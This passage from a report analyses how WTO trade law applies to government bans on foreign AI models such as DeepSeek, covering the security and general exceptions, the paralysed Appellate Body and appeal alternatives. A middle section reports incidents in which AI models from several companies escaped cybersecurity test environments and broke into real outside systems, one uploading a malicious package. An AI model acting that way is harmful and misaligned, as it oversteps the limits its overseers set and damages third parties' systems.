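| Block on a frontier model that failed a safety test | Emergency | No, unless an emergency already exists | High |
| Ban used as a bargaining chip | Good faith about the interest | Probably not | High if officials admit the purpose, otherwise low |

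The device ban has a sound security reason, since officials' prompts could reveal government plans. The security exception matters only for the parts of the ban that the purchasing rules may not protect, such as Virginia's rule for visitors' phones. The military supply clause would probably excuse even those parts of the Pentagon's ban.

A nationwide app ban would pass the plausibility test if the United States justified it by citing access to data. A panel might not treat Chinese hacking and military rivalry as an emergency, but it could if it preferred the 2019 definition to the 2022 ones. Taiwan would have a much better case than the United States, because China claims the island and regularly holds military exercises around it.

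The **block on a frontier model** (one of the most capable models available) would fail even if the test were excellent and the danger grave. Suppose a regulator found that a new Canadian model readily helped users make a biological weapon. Protecting the population from such an attack is clearly an essential security interest, and blocking the model is a plausible way to do it. But there would be no emergency in relations between the two countries. The same block on a Chinese model would fare better only if relations with China were already close to conflict, however dangerous the model was.

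A **ban used as a bargaining chip** is a restriction that the government offers to lift in return for something unrelated. In March 2025 President Trump suggested that he might reduce tariffs on China in exchange for its approval of a TikTok sale. China could argue that a government would not trade away a measure that it truly considered necessary for its security. The United States could reply that it was offering lower tariffs rather than weaker protection, and that the sale was the security measure. That reply is fairly strong for TikTok, but it would be much weaker if the government had offered to readmit an unchanged app in return for soybean purchases.

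Governments can also use restrictions to pressure other countries. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites an August 2026 Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition with China. If the United States banned a third country's AI services because that country had joined a Chinese scheme, it would have to explain what danger those services posed. A real emergency could still justify the ban, as it did Russia's restrictions.

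## Justifying a restriction by safety, privacy or public order

A regulator who blocks a dangerous Canadian model can't use the security exception, because there is no emergency in relations with Canada. The general exceptions, Article XX of the GATT and Article XIV of the GATS, don't require an emergency, so they suit most AI safety rules better. But they are harder to satisfy, because a panel decides for itself whether the measure was necessary and whether the government applied it fairly.

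### Which aims count

Article XIV of the GATS, as printed in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, excuses measures necessary to protect public morals, maintain public order, or protect human, animal or plant life or health. It also excuses measures necessary to secure compliance with laws that are consistent with the GATS, including laws on deceptive practices, the privacy of personal data, and safety. Article XX of the GATT has similar provisions on morals, life and health, and compliance with laws. It does not mention public order or privacy, but its list of laws is open-ended.

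In the gambling dispute, the panel defined public morals as a community's "standards of right and wrong conduct" and public order as preserving society's fundamental interests. A footnote to the GATS limits the public order defence to cases where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of those interests. A model that helps people make biological weapons would easily qualify as such a threat. A chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese politics is a harder case, though a government could argue that covert foreign censorship damages democratic debate.

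A government can justify a restriction on privacy or safety grounds only if the restriction enforces a law. Italy can point to the GDPR, which the Garante's order against DeepSeek enforces. Christakis and Raj list several failings by DeepSeek, including the use of personal data for training without a clear legal basis and the lack of age checks at launch. DeepSeek also had no representative in the EU until late May 2025. But Christakis and Raj question whether some regulators applied the GDPR's rules on data transfers correctly, since a company in China that collects data directly from users may not be "transferring" it in the legal sense. If a regulator misread the law, its government would struggle to show that a ban enforced it.

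To defend a restriction on privacy grounds, the United States would have to rely on a narrower law, because it has no general federal privacy law. The Justice Department's rule on sensitive data would be a poor choice because it names China and five other countries, and a law that breaches the GATS cannot support this defence.

### The necessity test

To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel first considers how important the government's aim is, then how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. It then compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives. The WTO's ruling in the gambling dispute describes necessity as an objective standard, so a panel considers the government's account of its purpose but need not accept it. A measure can be necessary without being indispensable, but it must be much closer to indispensable than to merely useful.

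The defending government must present evidence that its measure is necessary, but it does not have to identify and rule out every possible alternative. If the complaining government proposes an alternative, the defending government must show why it isn't reasonably available. An alternative doesn't count if it is only theoretical, prohibitively expensive or technically very difficult, or if it would not achieve the level of protection that the government has chosen. A small country without a testing institute could claim that testing foreign models is too expensive or difficult, but the United States hardly could, because it already tests them.

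### The ban on remote gambling

In the gambling dispute, the United States met the necessity test but lost on other grounds. It had defended three federal laws with evidence that remote betting worsened money laundering, fraud, underage gambling and addiction. The panel accepted that these concerns were very important, but faulted the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua before banning its services. The Appellate Body reversed this finding in 2005, reasoning that the outcome of negotiations is uncertain, so a panel cannot compare them with an existing law. Because Antigua had proposed no other suitable alternative, the Appellate Body found the laws necessary. By the same reasoning, a government would not have to negotiate with China before restricting a Chinese model.

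The defence then had to satisfy the opening clause, which trade lawyers call the chapeau. It bars a government from applying a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where like conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade. The United States argued that it did not discriminate, since its laws prohibited remote betting regardless of who supplied it.

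Antigua pointed out that American prosecutors had convicted an Antiguan operator under these laws but had not prosecuted four American companies with similar businesses. The Appellate Body thought these few cases proved little without evidence of how prosecutors generally enforced the laws. Antigua's stronger example was the Interstate Horseracing Act, which seemed on its face to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online. The United States argued that a civil statute could not implicitly repeal criminal laws, but the panel was not persuaded. Without deciding what the Act permitted, the Appellate Body held that the United States had not shown that its ban applied equally to foreign and domestic suppliers, and the defence failed for that reason alone.

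A ban on unsafe chatbots could fail in the same way if another law exempted the country's own start-ups. The United States might have done better if it had argued that there was a good reason for any discrimination.

### Acting on uncertain science

The *EC–Asbestos* ruling is more encouraging for safety regulators. The Appellate Body found that Canada had not proved asbestos to be "like" its substitutes. It also upheld France's defence under the health exception, despite Canada's arguments that the panel should have quantified the risk and that France could have allowed "controlled use" (safe working practices) instead of a ban.

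The WTO Appellate Body rejected both arguments. A government may describe a risk in qualitative terms and choose how much risk to accept. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and controlled use would have allowed some of it to continue, especially among builders and people doing their own home repairs. France could also allow substitutes that carried a smaller risk. Most usefully for AI, a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from a qualified and respected source.

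Experts' estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument relies on the precautionary principle, under which a government should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a possible irreversible harm. A government would not need to win that argument to defend a restriction at the WTO, where respected scientific support for its concern could be enough.

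A government that restricts foreign AI models to prevent human extinction would have to show that the restriction helps. Extinction warnings mostly concern the most capable models, and American companies build most of those, so a ban on Chinese chatbots would contribute little. The scientific evidence is also less settled than it was in the WTO dispute over France's asbestos ban, where all four of the panel's scientific experts agreed that asbestos endangered health. No such agreement exists on AI catastrophe. France's ban also covered both domestic and foreign asbestos, whereas a government that claims to accept no risk from foreign models would have to explain why it accepts some from domestic ones.

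### A moral defence of clean energy subsidies

In January 2026, a WTO panel rejected an American public morals defence without reaching the necessity test. The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate law, gave renewable energy projects a tax credit, with a bonus for those that used only American steel and iron and a minimum share of American-made components. China complained that the bonus discriminated against imports. *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu, 2026) describes how the United States conceded the breaches and relied entirely on that defence, arguing that the bonus protected Americans from Chinese practices such as forced labour, theft and unfair competition.

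The panel accepted that Americans hold moral standards against theft and forced labour. It did not accept a general moral standard against unfair competition, partly because the US government did similar things. According to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), China's evidence included American subsidies for chipmakers and executive orders that sought "dominance" in energy and AI.

The panel then found that Congress had not designed the bonus to protect morals. The law didn't mention morals, and officials such as Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had defended it on economic grounds. A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit, and up to 45 per cent of a project's components could come from China even under the strictest version of the rule. The steel rule also excluded steel from Japan, Canada and the EU, which the United States had not accused of any wrongdoing.

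Governments that restrict AI should note how the panel used the public record. Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* reports that when officials had labelled a concern economic or security-related, the panel treated it as different from a moral one. If an official promotes a ban on Chinese models as a way to keep America's lead in AI, the ban would be harder to defend later on moral grounds. Explanations that a government gives only after a complaint carry little weight, as Colombia found when it defended a tariff on clothing as a measure against money laundering. The label "security" would do less harm in a dispute over services, because the GATS also protects public order, and a society's fundamental interests could include its security.

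The Inflation Reduction Act panel's approach is open to challenge because it was stricter than the Appellate Body's in the Colombian case. In 2016 the Appellate Body reversed the panel in that case for ending its analysis too early, and asked only whether the tariff was "not incapable of" protecting morals. Under that easier standard, the United States would have reached the necessity test, but the credits for projects that used Chinese steel would have weakened its defense there too. The United States appealed the Inflation Reduction Act ruling, so it has no legal effect for now.

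Such defences rarely succeed. Rangel's *WTO General Exceptions*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that only two of 48 attempts succeeded in the WTO's first 26 years, both in disputes about conservation. Panels examined the exception closely in 40 cases. The defence failed in nine because the measure did not serve a listed aim, in 17 because the measure was not necessary or closely enough related to the aim, and in 12 because of the opening clause. The count somewhat understates the defence's chances, because it does not treat the asbestos case as a success and because governments tend to challenge measures that are hard to defend. The 12 failures under the opening clause show that a government can lose even when its aim is real and its measure is necessary.

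The EU's ban on seal products was one of these. The Appellate Body found it provisionally necessary to protect public morals, because of European concern for animal welfare, but not justified under the opening clause (Conconi and Voon 2015). The EU could not reconcile the exception for indigenous hunts with that concern. ASIL's *Animal Welfare, Public Morals and Trade* observes that panels have avoided second-guessing what a country considers immoral, but closely examine whether it discriminates in acting on that belief.

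### A nationwide ban on a Chinese chatbot

Suppose the United States banned the public from using DeepSeek's app and website, and defended the ban under Article XIV. China could propose three milder measures. DeepSeek could store American users' data in the United States with a company the government trusts. An independent laboratory could test each version of the model before release. DeepSeek could also disclose where it sends data and its model's known failures. The table shows how far each alternative would address the three usual reasons for a ban.

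| Alternative | Foreign access to data | Hostile manipulation | Unsafe model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local hosting | Mostly, if nobody in China has remote access | No | No |
| Independent testing | No | Partly, since tests can miss hidden instructions | Mostly |
| Disclosure | Partly, since users can avoid the service | Hardly at all | Partly |

**Unsafe behaviour** is the weakest ground for a ban, because testing addresses it directly. China lost a similar dispute over its rule that only certain state-owned companies could import books, films and recordings. It argued that these companies had to check the content to protect public morals, but the Appellate Body accepted an American suggestion that the Chinese government could do the checking itself, whoever the importer was. China could now argue that Washington should likewise check the model instead of excluding the supplier.

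If the United States cites **access to data**, the result is less certain. China would point out that Washington accepted local storage as part of the TikTok deal, and that South Korea let DeepSeek's app return after the company made changes. When a government has used a milder measure against the same problem, panels have treated that as a sign that the measure is available. The United States could reply that the TikTok deal also transferred control of the business, whereas DeepSeek would still own its chatbot and could change the software. Ireland's fine against TikTok, whose staff in China had accessed European data remotely, shows why control matters. Much would depend on whether DeepSeek agreed to independent supervision. If it refused to cooperate, as it did in Italy, a ban could be the only effective option.

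Manipulation is the hardest danger to remove by other means, but the government would first have to prove a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to public order. It would struggle to do so if its intelligence about DeepSeek were no more specific than what it had about TikTok, though it might still pass the plausibility test.

Users could also get around the ban with virtual private networks, which hide their location and, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*, make software difficult to ban. Evasion reduces a ban's contribution to its aim but probably doesn't prevent it from being justified, since people could evade the American gambling laws too, and the Appellate Body still found that those laws helped achieve their aims.

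Even if the ban passed the necessity test, China would raise the opening clause. Other chatbots also collect users' data and fail safety tests, so the United States would have to explain why it had banned only this one.

### American models that broke into outside systems

In 2026, American companies gave China a good argument for restricting foreign models on safety grounds. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were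 real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems.

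If the United States then barred only Chinese models on the grounds that AI agents may attack computer networks, it would be exempting companies whose models had already done so. Under the opening clause, a panel looks for a connection between the discrimination and the aim of the measure, and preventing such attacks would give no reason to treat American models better.

The United States can fairly reply that these incidents happened during tests, that the companies reported them, and that American authorities can question the companies' staff and order them to stop, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights. But each of these points supports a rule that doesn't mention nationality. The government could require every developer to report incidents and give inspectors access, and could set stricter conditions for releasing weights. Chinese and American companies alike could then stay in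 the market if they complied and would have to leave if they didn't.

The incidents matter much less to a ban based on access to data, because a break-in by Claude does not give the Chinese government anyone's chat history. They would also help a government defend a rule covering every developer, because they are evidence that the danger is real. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the break-ins, possibly that month. If the EU later restricted a Chinese model under the same law, it could cite those investigations as evidence of fairness. But a panel would want to see a pattern of enforcement, for the same reason that a few prosecutions proved little in the gambling case.

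### Legitimate distinctions in technical rules

The TBT agreement, which covers technical rules for goods, has a different test for justifying unequal effects. A rule that makes it harder for imports to compete is still lawful if the harm comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction, meaning a difference in treatment that serves the rule's purpose and that the government applies even-handedly. The menthol exemption in the American ban on flavoured cigarettes failed this test.

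A long dispute over tuna shows how a government can justify a restriction that falls mainly on foreign companies. The United States refused its "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by chasing and encircling dolphins, a method common in the Mexican fleet. In 2012 the Appellate Body found that the labelling rules were not even-handed, because they dealt thoroughly with this method but not with the dangers to dolphins from other methods in other oceans. The United States changed the rules twice. In December 2018 the Appellate Body accepted them because their strictness now matched the risk to dolphins in each fishery, even though Mexican companies still bore most of the burden.

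The same approach would work for an AI model in an insulin pump. A government could set stricter tests for pumps whose makers can change the software remotely than for pumps whose software is fixed. If most Chinese pumps had remote updates and most American pumps did not, Chinese makers would bear more of the cost. The rule could still be lawful if remote changes actually increased the danger and the government applied the same tests to American pumps with remote updates.

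The TBT agreement also lists national security as a legitimate aim of technical rules and does not require an emergency. A government can therefore set cybersecurity standards for imported robots or cars in peacetime, as long as the standards restrict trade no more than necessary. There is no equivalent provision for online chatbots, so a government whose test falls more heavily on foreign services has to defend it under Article XIV.

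### Choosing between the two exceptions

A government can use both the security exception and the general exceptions in one case. In its submission on the Inflation Reduction Act, USTR (2025) defended the bonus credits on moral grounds. It described a separate rule as expressly a matter of national security. That rule withheld a tax credit for electric cars if a "foreign entity of concern" was in the supply chain. China dropped its claim about the car credit after Congress ended the credit, so the panel did not rule on the security defence.

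| Question | Security exception | General exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need special circumstances? | Yes, usually an emergency in international relations | No |
| Who decides whether the measure is necessary? | The government, if the link to its security is plausible | The panel |
| Does a milder alternative matter? | No | Yes, it can defeat the defence |
| May the measure single out a country? | Yes | Only if the aim explains why |
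| What must the government prove about the danger? | That its concern is genuine and the measure plausibly related to it | That the danger is real and the measure helps to reduce it |

Galbraith and Wu suggest that governments may rely more on the security exception now that the moral defence has failed. Relying on it to ban all chatbots from a hostile country would be sensible if the two countries were close to war. Ukraine would have little trouble defending a ban on Russian chatbots, and would not have to test them first.

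The general exceptions fit rules that cover every developer, such as safety tests, privacy laws and duties to report incidents. Italy's order against DeepSeek fits them fairly well, because its data protection authority had enforced the same law against OpenAI. A test that kept a dangerous Canadian model off the market could also fit, if the test applied equally to domestic models and the developer could retake it.

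A peacetime US ban on the DeepSeek app fits neither exception well. Pleading both could also weaken each defence, because the more the United States stressed that China was a unique threat, the harder it would be to claim to be applying an ordinary safety standard to everyone.

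## What happens when a restriction breaks the rules

If a WTO panel rejected every defence of a US ban on a Chinese chatbot, the United States could stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. The EU could not do the same for a member country's ban, because the EU and China have agreed on a substitute for the Appellate Body.

### From a panel report to retaliation

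A panel's report goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every WTO member. The body adopts it within 60 days unless one side appeals or all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. Adoption makes the ruling binding on the two sides.

The losing government then has a "reasonable period", normally no more than 15 months, to change its measure. It usually owes nothing for trade lost in the meantime. If the United States banned DeepSeek for three years and lifted the ban on the last day of the reasonable period, China would get no compensation.

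If the government doesn't comply, it can offer compensation, usually lower barriers to other trade. If the two sides can't agree, the winning side can ask for permission to withdraw trade concessions equal in value to its losses, and arbitrators settle any dispute over the amount. The EU obtained such permission against the United States in late 2025, in a dispute over duties on Spanish olives, according to *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*. The United States had not appealed.

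Permission to retaliate is of little use to a small country. After winning the gambling dispute, Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.44 billion a year, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antigua's consumers, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection for American intellectual property instead. More than a decade later, it had not done so. The United States began withdrawing its commitment on gambling and negotiated compensation with the EU and others. A government that lost a case over AI could try to withdraw its commitment on computer services, but the compensation would cost far more because the sector is much larger.

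China could retaliate more effectively than Antigua, but the permitted amount might be small because it would depend on lost trade. DeepSeek gives away both its app and its weights, so the loss would mainly be what American customers would have paid for its API.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, but it has too few because the United States blocks every appointment. An appeal "into the void", as trade lawyers call it, therefore suspends the ruling indefinitely and keeps the winner from getting authorisation to retaliate.

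In January 2023 the United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong labelling rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the cases, and said that it would not comply with the rulings, according to *Straight to Rebalancing?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The metal tariffs stayed, and President Trump doubled them to 50 per cent in June 2025. China had imposed retaliatory duties on American goods in 2018 without waiting for permission. In August 2023 a panel found that those duties also broke the rules, and China appealed to the same body.

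The United States appealed the Inflation Reduction Act ruling on February 23, 2026. The next day it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 members to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reported that China expressed disappointment and the EU said the ruling showed the need for an appeal review.

According to Naidu, governments have now appealed more than thirty panel rulings to an Appellate Body that has no members to hear them, and developing countries filed over half of these appeals. On November 24, 2026, the United States blocked for the 102nd time a proposal to fill the vacancies, by then made on behalf of 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argued that the Appellate Body had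 created obligations that members never accepted, and said it had identified 56 examples of this from 2000 to 2019.

Later panels can still follow the reasoning of a blocked ruling, and some governments have given themselves the power to act on one. In 2021 the EU changed its law so that it could retaliate against a country that loses before a panel and then blocks the ruling by appealing to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body.

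### The interim appeal arrangement

Some members have replaced the Appellate Body among themselves with the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which began in 2020. It uses an article of the WTO's dispute rules that lets two governments agree to binding arbitration. A side that wants to appeal can ask the panel to suspend its work before the panel's report becomes official. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, then hear the appeal. Their award binds both sides without a vote of the members, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

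*The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) describes the arrangement after its first award, which concerned Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe. Colombia lost on most points and told WTO members in late 2025 that it had removed the elements that broke the rules. In July 2025, arbitrators ruled against China in a dispute with the EU over Chinese court orders that barred companies from pursuing patent lawsuits abroad. China has therefore already accepted binding review of a technology policy.

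Cambodia joined the arrangement in September 2026, bringing it to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia among the participants. The United States, India, South Korea, Indonesia and Russia are not members. The table applies these memberships to actual and hypothetical technology restrictions.

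| Measure | Likely complainant | Could the loser appeal into the void? |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on public use of DeepSeek | China | Yes |
| India's block on TikTok | China | Yes |
| South Korean ban on public use of DeepSeek | China | Yes |
| EU rules on high-risk suppliers | China | No |
| Australia's exclusion of Huawei from 5G | China | No |
| China's blocking of ChatGPT | United States | Yes |
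| Chinese block on France's Mistral | EU | No |

Because the United States has stayed out of the arrangement, China could block an American victory over its internet filters by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. Governments outside the arrangement can still agree on arbitration for a single case. *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the EU and Indonesia made an agreement that allows arbitration in a dispute over palm oil.

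The substitute could last a long time. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years and hope that every member will eventually join the arrangement.

### Paying for a security measure instead of defending it

The United States has proposed handling security disputes through non-violation claims instead. A government can bring such a claim against a measure that breaks no rule but takes away a benefit the government could reasonably have expected from the agreement. For example, if a country cut its tariff on foreign film and then rearranged its domestic market so that foreign film still couldn't sell, its trading partners could ask for an adjustment, but the country would not have to withdraw the measure.

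Washington was already calling this the proper remedy for security measures in 2019, in a statement quoted by International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Non-Violation Claims Against National Security Measures* (2019). The Biden administration turned the idea into a proposal in December 2024. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) reprints its main terms:

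1. The complaining government agrees not to challenge the use of the security exception.
2. The government that imposed the measure agrees not to contest the non-violation claim, provided the other side has not already retaliated.
3. Arbitrators calculate the harm.
4. The complaining government may withdraw tariff concessions of equal value.

Suppose the United States blocked a Canadian model that failed a safety test, and the developer had been earning $200 million a year from American customers. Canada would not argue that the block was unlawful. Arbitrators would estimate the loss, and Canada could raise tariffs on American goods by an equivalent amount, though the developer would receive nothing directly. The block would stay, even without an emergency in relations between the two countries.

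For a safety regulator, this would be better than the present security exception, which would not excuse the block at all. But a country would owe as much for a careful safety decision as for a protectionist one that did equal damage to trade. A regulator confident of its evidence might therefore prefer the general exceptions, under which a country that successfully defends its block owes nothing.

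Without new rules, a non-violation claim would be much less useful. No such claim has succeeded at the WTO, though a few did under the GATT before 1995. CSIS identifies three obstacles. The complaining government must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure, which is hard because the security exception was already in the treaty when it negotiated. The remedy is only a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", and scholars disagree about whether that includes retaliation. A panel must first find that the measure breaks no rule, which reopens the legal question the United States wants to avoid.

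Non-violation claims face a further obstacle in services, since the GATS allows them only over benefits that flow from a specific commitment. China could not bring one against India's block on TikTok so far as its complaint concerned computer services from abroad, because India never promised to open its market to them.

Supporters expect such claims to be faster because the two sides wouldn't argue about legality. CSIS attributes that view to Nicholas Lamp, a law professor, but rejects the proposal, arguing that it would teach governments to ask for forgiveness rather than permission. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog asked whether the United States, which was invoking security so often, was ready for the arbitrations that could follow.

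### The request that panels only take note

In March 2026 the Trump administration asked for an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions in the GATT, the GATS and TRIPS. Under that interpretation, each member would decide for itself whether its measure was necessary and whether a war, emergency or other listed circumstance existed. A panel could only record that the member had invoked the exception. The Biden administration had proposed the same interpretation and offered compensation, which the March request did not mention. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asked whether that offer still stood.

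Such an interpretation would settle most questions about foreign AI models in favour of the government that restricts them. A government would no longer need an emergency to justify banning DeepSeek or blocking a Canadian model.

The United States argues that litigation over security is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers necessary for its security. The record so far supports this, since no government has withdrawn a measure because it lost a security defence at the WTO. But most of the defeats were American, and the United States appealed them to a body it had disabled, so the record also reflects American policy.

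In December 2025 USTR also repeated its older argument that only a government can judge its own security interests. No panel has accepted that argument as a reason to end review.

Naidu, of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, objects that full self-judgment would give immunity to countries powerful enough to sustain a security claim. Poorer countries would have to keep defending their measures under the stricter general exceptions. China would benefit because it could cite security for excluding Micron or blocking ChatGPT, and the United States would have given up its right to ask a panel whether the claim was true.

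Members can adopt an interpretation by a three-fourths majority, or 125 of 166, so the proposal doesn't need unanimous support. Naidu considers this a viable route, but adoption seems a long way off. Members have never formally adopted an interpretation this way, and the WTO's founding agreement forbids using interpretations to get around the stricter rules on amendments.

Other governments have shown little support. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) reports that China and the African Group complained in their reform papers about the abuse of security exceptions, while Britain sought a solution acceptable to everyone. The European Union's *EU Submission on WTO Reform* accepted that a reformed system should accommodate different "security preferences" but called for enforceable rules instead of unilateral action. The EU also tied talks on dispute settlement to progress on other reforms, which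 weakens its demand for a working appeal court.

The ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 spent a day on reform and produced no meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In June members began a new phase with separate tracks on decision-making, development, fair competition and the WTO's foundations, but none devoted to the security exception. Talks on dispute settlement resumed separately that month, and in October members discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void. On dispute settlement, members have reportedly agreed only that developing countries need better access, and they still have differences on that point.

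### Security clauses in newer treaties

The United States also argues that many bilateral and regional agreements leave security decisions to governments. Several do, some more clearly than others.

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) lets a government apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, without listing the circumstances in which this applies. The CPTPP's clause does the same in nearly the same words. Neither clause requires a panel to accept a government's claim without question, so a panel could still require good faith. The US–Korea free trade agreement goes further, with a footnote stating that if a government invokes the security clause, the panel "shall find that the exception applies". This weakens the American reading of the GATT, since it shows that negotiators who wanted to exclude review could do so explicitly. But the evidence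 is limited, because the footnote was written some sixty years after the GATT.

The EU's agreements with Japan, Canada and Britain keep the WTO's approach, with a list of circumstances that can justify a security restriction, including war and emergencies. RCEP has a longer list, and its e-commerce chapter also lets governments restrict data transfers for security reasons and bars other members from disputing those restrictions.

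Some of these treaties also contain a duty that suits AI models better than the old WTO agreements do. The USMCA, the CPTPP and the US–Korea agreement forbid less favourable treatment of foreign "digital products", which include computer programs sent electronically, so a complainant would not have to settle whether downloaded weights are a good or a service. The USMCA rule also covers products whose developer is from another member country, so Canada could complain about a ban on a Canadian model even if an Ohio company hosted it. A digital product must be made for "commercial sale or distribution", however, and a government might argue that free open weights don't qualify.

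| Agreement | What a panel could review under the security clause | Main duty that an AI ban might break | Is China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA | Probably good faith only | Equal treatment of digital products | No |
| CPTPP | Probably good faith only | Equal treatment of digital products | No, though it applied in 2021 |
| US–Korea | Nothing | Equal treatment of digital products | No |
| EU agreements with Japan, Canada and Britain | Whether a listed circumstance exists | Commitments on services | No |
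| RCEP | Whether a listed circumstance exists, but not security limits on data transfers | Commitments on services | Yes |
| WTO e-commerce agreement | Whether a listed circumstance exists | Few, since it has no general ban on discrimination | Yes |

The WTO e-commerce agreement incorporates the security exceptions of the GATT and the GATS. The United States declined to support the text in July 2024, citing the security clause as one reason. The agreement covers matters such as electronic signatures, spam and customs duties, so even if it became part of WTO law, it would hardly limit a government's ability to ban a chatbot.

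China therefore has little to gain from using these treaties against the United States or the EU, but they matter more between allies. Canada could challenge a US ban on a Canadian model before a USMCA panel, whose rulings neither side can appeal. The United States would have a strong defence if it cited security in good faith, but a weaker one if it cited only ordinary product safety.

Governments have not always complied with USMCA rulings. In December 2024 a panel ruled against Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn, which Mexico had defended on health grounds, and Mexico dropped them within weeks. The United States lost a case over car parts in January 2023 and did not change its policy.

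### Why governments may still care

**Reciprocal bans** don't require a ruling, as China's threat of countermeasures over the EU's cybersecurity proposal shows. The United States is more exposed to them than most countries because its companies sell AI services around the world. If it insists that a government's word is enough to justify a ban on DeepSeek, other governments can use the same argument to ban Claude, and could cite the incidents in which American models broke into outside systems.

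Domestic law sometimes gives trade commitments more force than the WTO can. EU courts rarely let companies rely on WTO rules, but the European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaching the EU's trade commitments. It did so after a 2017 Hungarian law made it impossible for the Central European University to keep operating there as before. In 2020 the court ruled that Hungary had denied national treatment under the GATS. It rejected Hungary's public order defense because Hungary had not shown a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. If one EU country banned a Chinese chatbot on weak evidence, the Commission could bring the same kind of case, and the country could not block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions.

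A company can sometimes claim compensation directly from a government under an investment treaty, which protects foreign investors. Huawei brought such a claim against Sweden in 2022 over its exclusion from 5G networks. DeepSeek would find it difficult to bring one against a country where it has users but no office or other investment.

Reputation probably matters less. Governments have appealed more than thirty rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear them, and this suggests that embarrassment does not deter them much. Reputation may matter more to countries that depend on others' compliance. Dozens of them have joined the interim appeal arrangement, even though it can produce binding rulings against them.

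Bargaining is the best-documented reason to bring a case. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) compiled 327 disputes brought against the United States, the EU, China and Russia from 1995 to September 2025, and concluded that great powers use litigation partly as leverage. The United States was the target in 165 of the disputes, and it brought nearly half of those against China.

A case can help in a negotiation even if nobody enforces the ruling. In July 2026 a panel issued its report on China's complaint about Turkish measures on electric vehicles. The two governments have since asked members several times to postpone adopting it while they negotiate, most recently until December 17. In 2023 India dropped its complaint about the American steel tariffs as part of a package that settled six disputes. The United States agreed to exempt more Indian metal from the tariffs, and India removed retaliatory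 duties on American products such as apples and almonds. China's complaint about the chip controls still has no panel after four years, but it could also help in a negotiation.

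## What this means for AI safety cooperation between rival blocs

The United States and China restrict each other's AI while negotiating over its dangers, and some officials do both. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI at one meeting in New York, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

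### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open a new dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University.

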